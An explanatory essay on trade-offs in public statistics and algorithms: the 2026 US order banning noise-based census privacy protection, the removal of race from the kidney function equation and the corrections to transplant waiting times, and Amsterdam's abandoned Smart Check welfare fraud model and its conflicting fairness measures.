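There is a decent argument for the ban, though the evidence is thin. If a block has 12 residents, "between 10 and 14" is true, while a count of "17" produced by adding noise is false. Readers who know that the office rounds to the nearest 5 also know that no figure is off by more than 2, whereas users of the 2020 census had no margins of error. A small-town clerk could also explain rounding to the council in one sentence.

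A defender might go further and argue that it is wrong in itself for a government to publish figures it has deliberately falsified, just as statisticians hold that misleading charts are wrong. I doubt the comparison holds, because an office that announces its noise and publishes the amount deceives nobody. An office also publishes a figure it knows to be wrong when it rounds 12 to 10.

BEA's defence is more practical. The agency had researched noise infusion and "was poised to go that route" before the order, then turned to aggregation and rounding, which it says let it publish more data. It presumably means more than if it had left cells blank, since adding noise would also have let it publish those cells.

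There is also a democratic argument for the order. Deciding how much risk to accept means choosing between values, and in 2020 a committee of Bureau executives made that choice. A cabinet secretary answers to an elected president, which partly answers Ben Green's complaint about unaccountable experts. The Data Foundation, a research organisation that works on government data, considers the balance between accuracy and confidentiality a legitimate matter for policy, but warns that a policy can demand more than any method can deliver.

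Statisticians who publicly defend the order are hard to find, apart from the officials carrying it out. Brookings' *What's the noise?* mentions supporters who find the older methods more transparent, but names none of them. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) reports that even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concerns about the order. Anyone who thinks the 2010 tables were safe enough has a reason to bring back swapping, but the Bureau reads the order as banning swapping too.

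### Whether the ban makes statistics more accurate

The privacy researcher Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool can only make the trade-off worse. Narrowing the choice can't improve the best option, as with fairness requirements in machine learning. Desfontaines says the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the reconstruction attack.

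A ban can still lead to better tables if the people choosing the method would otherwise choose badly, and the Department may believe the Bureau did so in 2020. But the Department could instead have set an accuracy target and let the Bureau find the method that met it with the least risk.

Coarsening doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose a mapmaker builds an electoral district from 500 blocks, each with two Black residents. If counts are rounded to the nearest 5, every block shows zero Black residents, and so does the district, although 1,000 live there. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would leave single blocks about as wrong, but the errors would mostly cancel, and the district total would typically be off by about 32 people. Raising negative counts to zero would bring back some bias, as it did in 2020. Probabilistic rounding would also avoid the bias, but the total would typically be off by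 about 55. The Bureau could publish a good total for the county, but someone drawing a new boundary needs the block counts.

Grouping can also fail to protect anyone, as Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, illustrates with breweries. Cynthia Dwork is a Harvard computer scientist who pioneered differential privacy, and other leading researchers signed the piece with her. In a version of the example with invented numbers, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau may not reveal any firm's number of employees, so it publishes only totals that cover two firms:

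- North Bend's two firms have 17 employees.
- The county's two bottling companies have 13.
- The county's two publicly owned firms, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company, have 20.

Adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second cancels out both bottling companies and leaves North Bend's brewery counted twice, so the brewery has (17 + 20 − 13)/2 = 12 employees. Withholding the total for publicly owned firms would prevent this, but the Bureau would have to find every such combination among all the figures it publishes. The attack on the 2010 census worked the same way on a national scale.

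### Who chose the method

Many of the order's critics object as much to how the Department made the decision as to the order itself. The order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls it unprecedented as far as its staff know. At the August meeting, at least three speakers accepted that putting accuracy first is a policy choice but said the agency's experts should choose the method.

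That distinction is useful, though not as clean as the speakers suggested, because the 2020 budget looked technical but contained a large judgement about values. Still, a minister can ask for accurate figures without specifying the algorithm. The 2020 process had serious faults, but the Bureau published demonstrations, heard complaints and changed the system in response. In 2026 the Department issued the ban before the Bureau began working out what it would mean for each product.

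Critics also suspect the motive behind the order. Dwork and her co-signers point to the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, who now runs the White House budget office. An explainer from the group complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship, but Title 13 requires preventing outsiders from doing that. The complaint is good evidence of what some opponents of noise wanted, but it doesn't establish why the Department acted, and a bad motive wouldn't make rounding less accurate. The missing evidence is the stronger objection because it would count against the order even if everyone involved had meant well.

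Opponents of the 2020 method had already gone to court. Republican officials in Alabama sued before the redistricting data came out, and the case was later dropped. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by the presidential adviser Stephen Miller, brought the Florida lawsuit to force the Bureau to release new 2020 results, although the Bureau had added no noise to the state populations. A three-judge court ruled that the deadline for suing had passed. The group refiled, and as of June 2026 it was still challenging another statistical technique from the 2020 census, Michigan Public reports.

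### Effects by December 2026

The order first visibly disrupted the American Community Survey, which asks households every year about topics such as income, commuting and health insurance. In August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the survey's 2025 one-year estimates while it looked for methods that complied with the order. In September the Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to protest against an indefinite delay.

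The estimates appeared on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables that have small cells with those of the previous four years, and found no conclusive evidence of systematic cuts. This counts against the gloomiest predictions, at least for now. But the one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few supplementary tables, where coarsening does the least damage. They never covered the widow's town of 2,000. A full set of tables also doesn't show that the people in them are safe, since an agency can keep the detail by accepting a higher risk of disclosure.

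The five-year estimates, which also cover small places, will be a harder test. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. Even these estimates will mix four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones.

| Product | Position under the order |
|---|---|
| One-year American Community Survey | Published late, with no clear loss of detail in a sample of tables |
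| Five-year American Community Survey | Expected in January 2027; full change of method by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns (jobs by industry and place) | Bureau looking for an alternative to noise |
| Job and commuting statistics built on state records | Noise continues for now where agreements with 12 states require it |
| Main economic indicators | Mostly unaffected, as they already use suppression |
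| 2030 census | Bureau redesigning the protection; demonstration data due in mid-2027 |

The ban also does not cover statistics the Bureau has already published, or data it shares with BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's employees may still use noise in a working paper or journal article if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. This exception makes some sense if the ban is meant to protect trust in official figures, but very little if the objection is that noise is bad statistics.

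Researchers who need more detail can apply to work in secure government data centres, which may suit a university economist but is not much use to a rural official. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people, and expects that even some county figures may be difficult to publish.

The largest effects would come with the 2030 census. The Bureau last published redistricting data without noise in 1980. Those files had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and figures for blocks only in some areas. John Abowd, who led the 2020 changes, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened data unusable. He has an obvious stake in the argument, but the 1980 files suggest he is right that banning noise would make the data less useful.

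The mid-2027 demonstration should at least let outsiders test the proposals more fairly than they could last time. It will include a simulated version of the unprotected census file, so they can measure how much each proposal reduces accuracy. Before 2020, they had to compare the new system's output with tables that swapping had already altered.

Leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity, Jarosz and colleagues report. The order doesn't require this, because it governs how agencies publish statistics, not what they ask. Not collecting the answers would prevent them from leaking, but nobody could then use the census to check whether new districts discriminate against minority voters. A new administration could revoke the order before the count begins, though the Bureau would already have spent years planning to publish the results without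 noise.

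## Taking race out of the kidney function equation

US doctors have had to decide whether a medical formula should give patients different results because of their race. For about two decades, laboratories reported better kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test result, age and sex. In 2021 kidney specialists recommended a formula that ignores race. The new formula still had the error that the race term was meant to correct, but distributed it differently among patients. Using a second blood test did more to reduce the error.

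### One blood test, two results

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted for body size. A rate that stays below 60 usually counts as chronic kidney disease. Doctors can measure GFR by infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, but that is too laborious for routine use. Laboratories instead calculate an estimate, the eGFR, from the blood level of creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly.

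Creatinine also varies for reasons unrelated to the kidneys, so the equations adjust for age and sex. Researchers added race in 1999, after finding that Black patients had more creatinine on average than white patients with the same measured GFR. An earlier formula had relied on data from 249 white men. Specialists at the time saw the adjustment as an advance, Delgado, Baweja and colleagues recall in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*. Some attributed the difference to muscle mass, but nobody has established the cause. The 1999 equation raised Black patients' results by 21.2% and its 2009 successor by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration*.

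For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

If a white man and a Black man are both 65 and have a creatinine level of 3.2, the white man's eGFR is 19 and the Black man's is 19 × 1.159, or 22. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to about 20. The white man could start waiting, but the Black man could not until his kidneys got worse or he went on dialysis. In effect, his threshold was 20/1.159, or 17.3, on the scale used for everyone else.

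Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner without the race term, but also that the usual estimates poorly matched directly measured kidney function. The race term therefore delayed some patients, but the earlier date was not necessarily correct.

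### How the task force chose

Some hospitals made changes on their own. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the race term in 2017. The laboratory at a San Francisco hospital kept both results but labelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, told Titus (2021) that this "stereotyped ethnic groups even more".

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, a charity, and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney specialists' professional body, set up a task force to find a common approach. Powe and the nephrologist Cynthia Delgado led it, and its members included patients, a pharmacist and a laboratory scientist. The members told one another their initial leanings and agreed to consider the clinical, psychological and financial "tradeoffs of benefits and harms" and to balance them across racial groups. They kept their discussions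 confidential so that people would speak freely.

The task force heard from 97 experts and took testimony from about 450 other people, including patients, students and clinicians. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, it identified 26 approaches and judged them by six criteria:

- whether laboratories had a standardised test for the blood marker;
- how easily laboratories could adopt the approach;
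- how diverse the people used to develop it were;
- how well it matched measured GFR;
- what it would do to medical care, research and the tracking of disease;
- how well it served patients.

The third criterion was hard to meet because an equation can leave out race and still reflect only white patients. Titus reports that seven of the 12 approaches that didn't use race came from studies with no Black participants.

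The task force narrowed the list to five approaches. In September 2021, it recommended a new creatinine equation that omits race, and wider use of a second marker, cystatin C, to confirm the result (American Society of Nephrology, 2021). It also called for research into better markers. It argued that the new equation's likely consequences did not disproportionately affect any one group.

The task force balanced values within a fixed limit, because the two organisations had already called for equations without race in March 2021, before it finished. After that, it was in practice choosing among race-free approaches. Outsiders could examine the criteria and the evidence, but not the members' arguments with one another. Four members, including Powe, had also helped develop the new equations, so they understood the evidence unusually well but were partly judging their own work.

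### Moving the error between groups

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, tested the equations on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, 579 of whom were Black. The table gives the median error in each group, in the same units as GFR, and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

| Equation | Error, Black patients | Error, other patients | Gap between groups | Within 30%, Black / other |
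|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| 2009, race term left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine, no race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, no race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

Leaving out the race term, as Beth Israel did, roughly doubled the size of the error for Black patients and reversed its direction. The new creatinine equation halved that error but made the estimates for everyone else less accurate. The difference in error between the two groups stayed at 7.6.

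A simplified example shows why. Suppose that, at a certain age and creatinine level, the true GFR averages 60 for patients who aren't Black and 69.5 for Black patients, as a race term of 1.159 implies. An equation without race has to give both groups the same estimate. If it gives 60, it is right on average for the first group and 9.5 too low for Black patients. If it gives 63, it is 3 too high for the first group and 6.5 too low for Black patients. Any estimate between 60 and 69.5 produces errors that add up to 9.5.

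The equation's result depends on who was in the studies used to build it. About 31.5% of the participants were Black, and 60 + 0.315 × 9.5 is 63. Inker and colleagues tried every share from 0 to 100% and found that changing the share altered each group's error but not the gap between the two errors. The share of Black participants therefore acted as a weight that determined how much accuracy one group lost for the other's benefit. Nobody had chosen it for that purpose, since it came from ten older studies.

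The new equation gives both 65-year-old men a result of 21, regardless of race. The Black man's result falls from 22 to 21, which is still too high to start waiting. The white man's rises from 19 to 21, so he no longer qualifies.

Whether the new equation is fairer depends on how fairness is measured. The shares of estimates within 30% of the true value are now almost equal, at 87.2% and 86.5%. But a Black patient and a white patient with the same true GFR can expect results 7.6 apart, more than twice the old gap. Amsterdam had the same difficulty with measuring fairness when it tried to build a fair welfare fraud model.

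Banning race from the equation doesn't settle who should bear the error either. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of the marker, reports that Europe's federation of laboratory medicine kept the 2009 equation but stopped using its separate value for Black patients, partly because fewer Black people live in Europe. That policy is also race-free, but it leaves nearly all the error with Black patients.

The first row of the table calls for caution. When Inker and colleagues allowed for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the old equation was accurate on average for Black patients and slightly too low for everyone else. This adjustment didn't change the gap between the groups. The evidence is therefore strong that removing the race term widened the gap, but weak that including it did.

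### A second marker

Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter out of the blood. Its level differs little between Black patients and others with the same GFR, so the equation that uses it alone never needed a race term. Cystatin C alone is no more accurate than creatinine, but the two together are more accurate than either.

Adding cystatin C reduces the gap between the groups, while changing the weight only divides the error between them. The earlier equation that combined the two markers had a race term of 1.08. In the simplified example, the difference between the groups falls from 9.5 to 4.8, which leaves about half as much error to divide. In the tests, the race-free equation with both markers was almost exactly right on average for Black patients. For both groups, it also came within 30% of the true value more often than the 2009 equation. Its one disadvantage was a larger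 average error for other patients, 2.9 compared with 0.5 for the 2009 equation.

*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that a separate team led by Chi-yuan Hsu reached a similar conclusion. In their data, creatinine equations without race misclassified patients even after the researchers accounted for other influences on creatinine. With cystatin C, including race made no difference to accuracy.

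Better measurement can therefore shrink a trade-off. With creatinine alone, a laboratory that stopped using race had to accept a much wider gap between the groups. Measuring cystatin C made better trade-offs possible than creatinine alone allowed. This fits Fazelpour's argument that the problem may lie in the measurements rather than the values.

The improvement costs money and takes time. Titus reports that in 2021 only about 2% of US laboratories ran the cystatin C test themselves, and the rest had to send samples away. This explains why the task force recommended the creatinine equation for everyone immediately, but the second marker mainly for people who have or might have kidney disease. The first test is good enough for most adults because their kidney function is far from any threshold. For the men whose estimate is 21, a second test could determine whether they start waiting for a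 transplant this year, so it should be routine for patients like them.

### Does race belong in the formula at all?

Some doctors treat the ban on race as a side constraint and would reject a race term even if it improved accuracy. The American Society of Transplantation calls race "a social and not a biological construct" and considers its use in clinical algorithms medically unsound. Under the 2009 equation, a patient with one Black parent and one white parent could get a result of 19 or 22 depending on which race box somebody ticked, and no fact about the patient's kidneys determines which box is right.

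Defenders of the term can answer that a social category may still predict something useful. Doctors don't need to know why creatinine differs between groups to correct for the difference, and age is also a crude guide to any one person's muscle. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. He cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who aren't Black. Some of them will have the disease, since the new equation overestimates their kidney function.

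Williams is right that the loss of accuracy matters, but "the same treatment" is too strong, because even the old equation left a gap of 3.2 between the groups in the tests. More importantly, the harm from an error depends on its direction and on the decision. An estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that is unsafe for people with failing kidneys but safe for this patient. An estimate that is too high has the opposite effects. A single figure for accuracy doesn't show these differences. Someone who wants to favour Black patients because they suffer kidney failure about three times as often as white Americans would still have to ask which decision the estimate is for.

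Opponents of the race term have a similar gap in their argument. Their principle rules out the 2009 equation, but it permits both the European policy and the American one, which treat Black patients very differently. They need a further argument about how to share the error.

Measuring cystatin C makes the dispute less important but doesn't settle it. Among equations that use both creatinine and cystatin C, the gap between groups is 1.9 in the older one, which includes race, and 3.0 in the new one, which doesn't. That difference of about 1 is small for a test that doctors accept if it is within 30%, or 18 either way at a GFR of 60. Someone who thinks race has no place in medicine can therefore leave it out and widen the gap only slightly, provided that the laboratory also measures cystatin C.

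### Giving back waiting time

Healio (2023) reports that in June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, required hospitals to use equations without a race term. This change did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. OPTN first proposed to let hospitals correct their records voluntarily, with participation "encouraged, but not mandatory", but its board then chose a fixed rule. HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes the policy, which took effect on 5 January 2023 and requires every hospital to check its list and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed.

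Over the next six months, 506 patients with corrected times received a kidney, according to UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the network. The American Kidney Fund describes a man named Craig who received a kidney that year, a few days after learning that he would be credited with four years.

The best evidence on the policy's results is a March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates had been credited with a median of 1.7 additional years of waiting time, when the average wait is three to five years. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group whose researchers took part, reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy, a design that HealthDay (2026) describes as quasi-experimental.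 Because the policy was not randomly assigned, other changes in the same years may explain part of the increase.

A kidney from a dead donor can go to only one person, so moving some patients up the list should move others down. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in such transplants for candidates who weren't Black, and a doctor quoted by ConsultantLive concluded that the correction took nothing away from others, which goes a little too far. Suppose Black candidates hold a third of the listings and the supply of kidneys is fixed. A gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for them would then mean a loss of about 2.7 per 1,000 for everyone else, which would be harder to detect. Overall transplant rates also rose slightly during the study, which could have hidden the loss. The correction is still easy to defend, because it removes an advantage the old equation gave other candidates. Waldron's objection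 to imposing losses on a few people for everyone else's benefit has much less force here, because the larger group is losing only an advantage it should not have had.

The rule also missed many of the people it was meant to help. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 |
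| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients who received waiting time gained 2.7 years on average, and one gained 21 years. But almost as many got nothing because nobody could find an old blood test. OPTN (2025) has since required hospitals to write down which sources they will search and to record the results. This should make the searches more consistent, but it can't recover results that laboratories no longer have. The network could let hospitals estimate the missing date from later tests. Some patients would get too much time or too little, though an estimate might be fairer than giving nothing to patients whose previous doctors kept poor records.

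The correction also can't help people who never joined the list. OPTN (2024) found that Black candidates' chances of joining the list and qualifying for waiting time improved in the two years after the ban on race-based estimates. However, Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, notes that hospitals have applied the correction unevenly, and that Black patients still don't receive transplants in proportion to their much higher rate of kidney failure. The equation was only one cause of this disparity. Delgado and colleagues point out that doctors were already referring Black patients to specialists later than others before eGFR came into wide use.

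### Effects outside the transplant list

Researchers know less about the new equation's effects on everyone else. Williams's figure of 5.51 million is a projection, and Powe told Titus that the task force had also relied largely on simulations, which didn't show how doctors and patients would behave. The people most likely to be harmed are hard to find, because a patient who loses a diagnosis, or never gets one, has no waiting time to correct and may not know that anything has changed.

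The change is also incomplete. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties that have moved away from race-based tools, but McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging nationwide use of race-free estimates in medication decisions. Until hospitals all use the same equation, the white man of 65 could have an eGFR of 19 at one hospital and 21 at the next, and his new doctor might think his kidneys had improved.

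## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

Like the kidney specialists, Amsterdam's welfare department tried to make a formula fairer by leaving out sensitive characteristics, but found that its errors still affected some groups more than others. The model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The city started work on it in 2019, spent roughly half a million euros, and abandoned it in November 2023 after a trial on real applicants. A council of welfare recipients had told the city to stop 20 months earlier, and most of the council's reasons would have applied even to a perfectly even-handed model.

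Outsiders know an unusual amount about Smart Check. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of such systems in actual use are still comparatively few. Amsterdam gave the model and its documentation to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead wrote tests for officials to run on the real data and received only totals. The journalists had to trust those totals but saw no sign of tampering.

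### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review story, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The applicant may have to wait for the money during the investigation.

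The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people but find problems more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

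Officials had good reasons to be careful. With the help of an algorithm, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. A court had ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. Amsterdam itself had once used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

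For Smart Check, the city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up the contribution of each fact so officials can see why a score is high. It used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a manual on making the city's models fair, warns that such omissions are often not enough. In its example, a school removes nationality from its admissions model but still admits hardly any foreign applicants, because the model also uses postcodes.

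A flag from Smart Check led to a review by employees, not an automatic rejection. According to the model's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided.

The weakest part was the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, pointed out that a model trained on past decisions can repeat past prejudice. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with fraud.

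The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The projected savings would have covered this in under three months, so cost alone was a weak reason not to try the model.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The city still had to decide what equal treatment meant. Suppose groups A and B each have 2,000 applicants, and a model works equally well for both. In each group, it finds 70% of the applications with a serious error, and 80% of its flags are correct. The groups differ only in their error rates. Half of group A's applications contain a serious error, compared with a fifth of group B's.

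| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 1,000 | 400 |
| Errors found | 700 | 280 |
| Applicants flagged | 875 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those without an error | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 8.75% | 3.5% |

Someone in group A who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to face a pointless investigation as someone in group B who did the same. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from an equation:

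FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without an error whom the model flags. The true rate of errors in the group is p, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR is the share of errors the model misses. The equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7, or 4.4%, for group B. If p differs between the groups while PPV and FNR are the same, the false positive rates must differ too. Chouldechova was writing about the Broward County reoffending score, where the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

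*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. It sets three conditions: a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of an error in both groups, people with an error should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people without one. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same true error rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies equally to a caseworker who estimates them by instinct.

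### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the last row of the table, which its developers called the false positive share. An investigation without good cause harms the applicant, and the city wanted each group to bear that harm equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

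The choice mattered a great deal. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the city's first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
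| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those without an error | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the second measure and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but they were 70% more likely if the comparison covered only people whose applications were in order.

The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because it divides by the whole group, including the people who did make an error. It shows how much unnecessary investigation a community undergoes, while the last row gives the risk that an applicant who made no error will be investigated. The city was concerned about harm to people who had done nothing wrong, so the last row seems the better measure of that harm.

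Equalising wrong flags can also make the city miss more errors. In the invented example, suppose the city wants to cut group A's wrong flags from 175 to 70, to match group B's, but can't make the flags more reliable. It then has to flag only 350 people in group A, and will miss 720 of the group's 1,000 errors instead of 300. Some of the people whose errors are missed will receive too much money and have to repay it later, which is the harm Smart Check was supposed to prevent.

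### Correcting the first model

The city tested the first model on about eleven months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

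The developers knew the project would end if they couldn't correct the model's bias, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others while the model learned. Suppose 60 out of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had an error, compared with 40 out of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case, and each of the 40 without an error as one and a quarter, both groups add up to 50. Reversing these weights for the Western applicants also gives 50 and 50, so nationality no longer predicts an error in the weighted data.

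After the change, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

Whether reweighting made the data more truthful depends on why the groups differed. If past investigators had been too hard on migrants, reweighting corrected for their prejudice. But if migrants really did make more mistakes, perhaps because they had to fill in forms in an unfamiliar language, reweighting taught the model something false for the sake of equal treatment. The city couldn't easily tell which was true, because its evidence about who had made errors came from the same investigators.

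The developers corrected only for nationality. After that, the groups' false discovery rates were much further apart, and the model's existing bias against full-time parents was worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. There is too little data to check every such group, because eight yes-or-no characteristics would divide the 3,400 training cases into 256 groups of about 13 people each, far too few to measure an error rate.

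The mathematics shows only that the gaps can't all disappear. Lighthouse Reports goes further when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The first model's figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had an error. A perfect model would therefore have reduced the difference between the groups' flagging rates from 18 percentage points to 13 and closed the other three gaps in the table. Better information can narrow several gaps at once, as cystatin C did for kidney patients, but Amsterdam had no equivalent second test.

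### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The journalists found that it flagged more people than before, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved attention. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, as the caseworkers had done. It was also biased against applicants with children, which the city had not checked for.

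The model flagged too many applicants because errors were much more common in its training data than among ordinary applicants. This made the cutoff of 0.56 too low, and the city could have raised it.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the model flagged 200 people, half of them wrongly. A 22% gap would then mean that 55 women and 45 men were wrongly flagged. A model with no sex bias would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. This may be why the city calls the bias test inconclusive on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam.

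The same account reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists. Accounts even differ on what the pilot compared. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports describes the model replacing the caseworkers completely, which left the city nothing to compare it with. The pilot is good evidence that Smart Check wasn't ready for use, but much weaker evidence that the model was less fair than the people it would have replaced.

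### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. De Zwart advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city had required that Smart Check not discriminate unintentionally, and its staff couldn't say with certainty that the model met this requirement. The city council agreed with the decision in April 2024.

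The condition worked as a fixed and very demanding rule, since no trial with 1,600 applications could prove that a model never discriminates. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened.

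The city did not apply the same condition to its caseworkers, though its own tests had found bias in their work. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was troubled that the city had in effect chosen to return to a biased process. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

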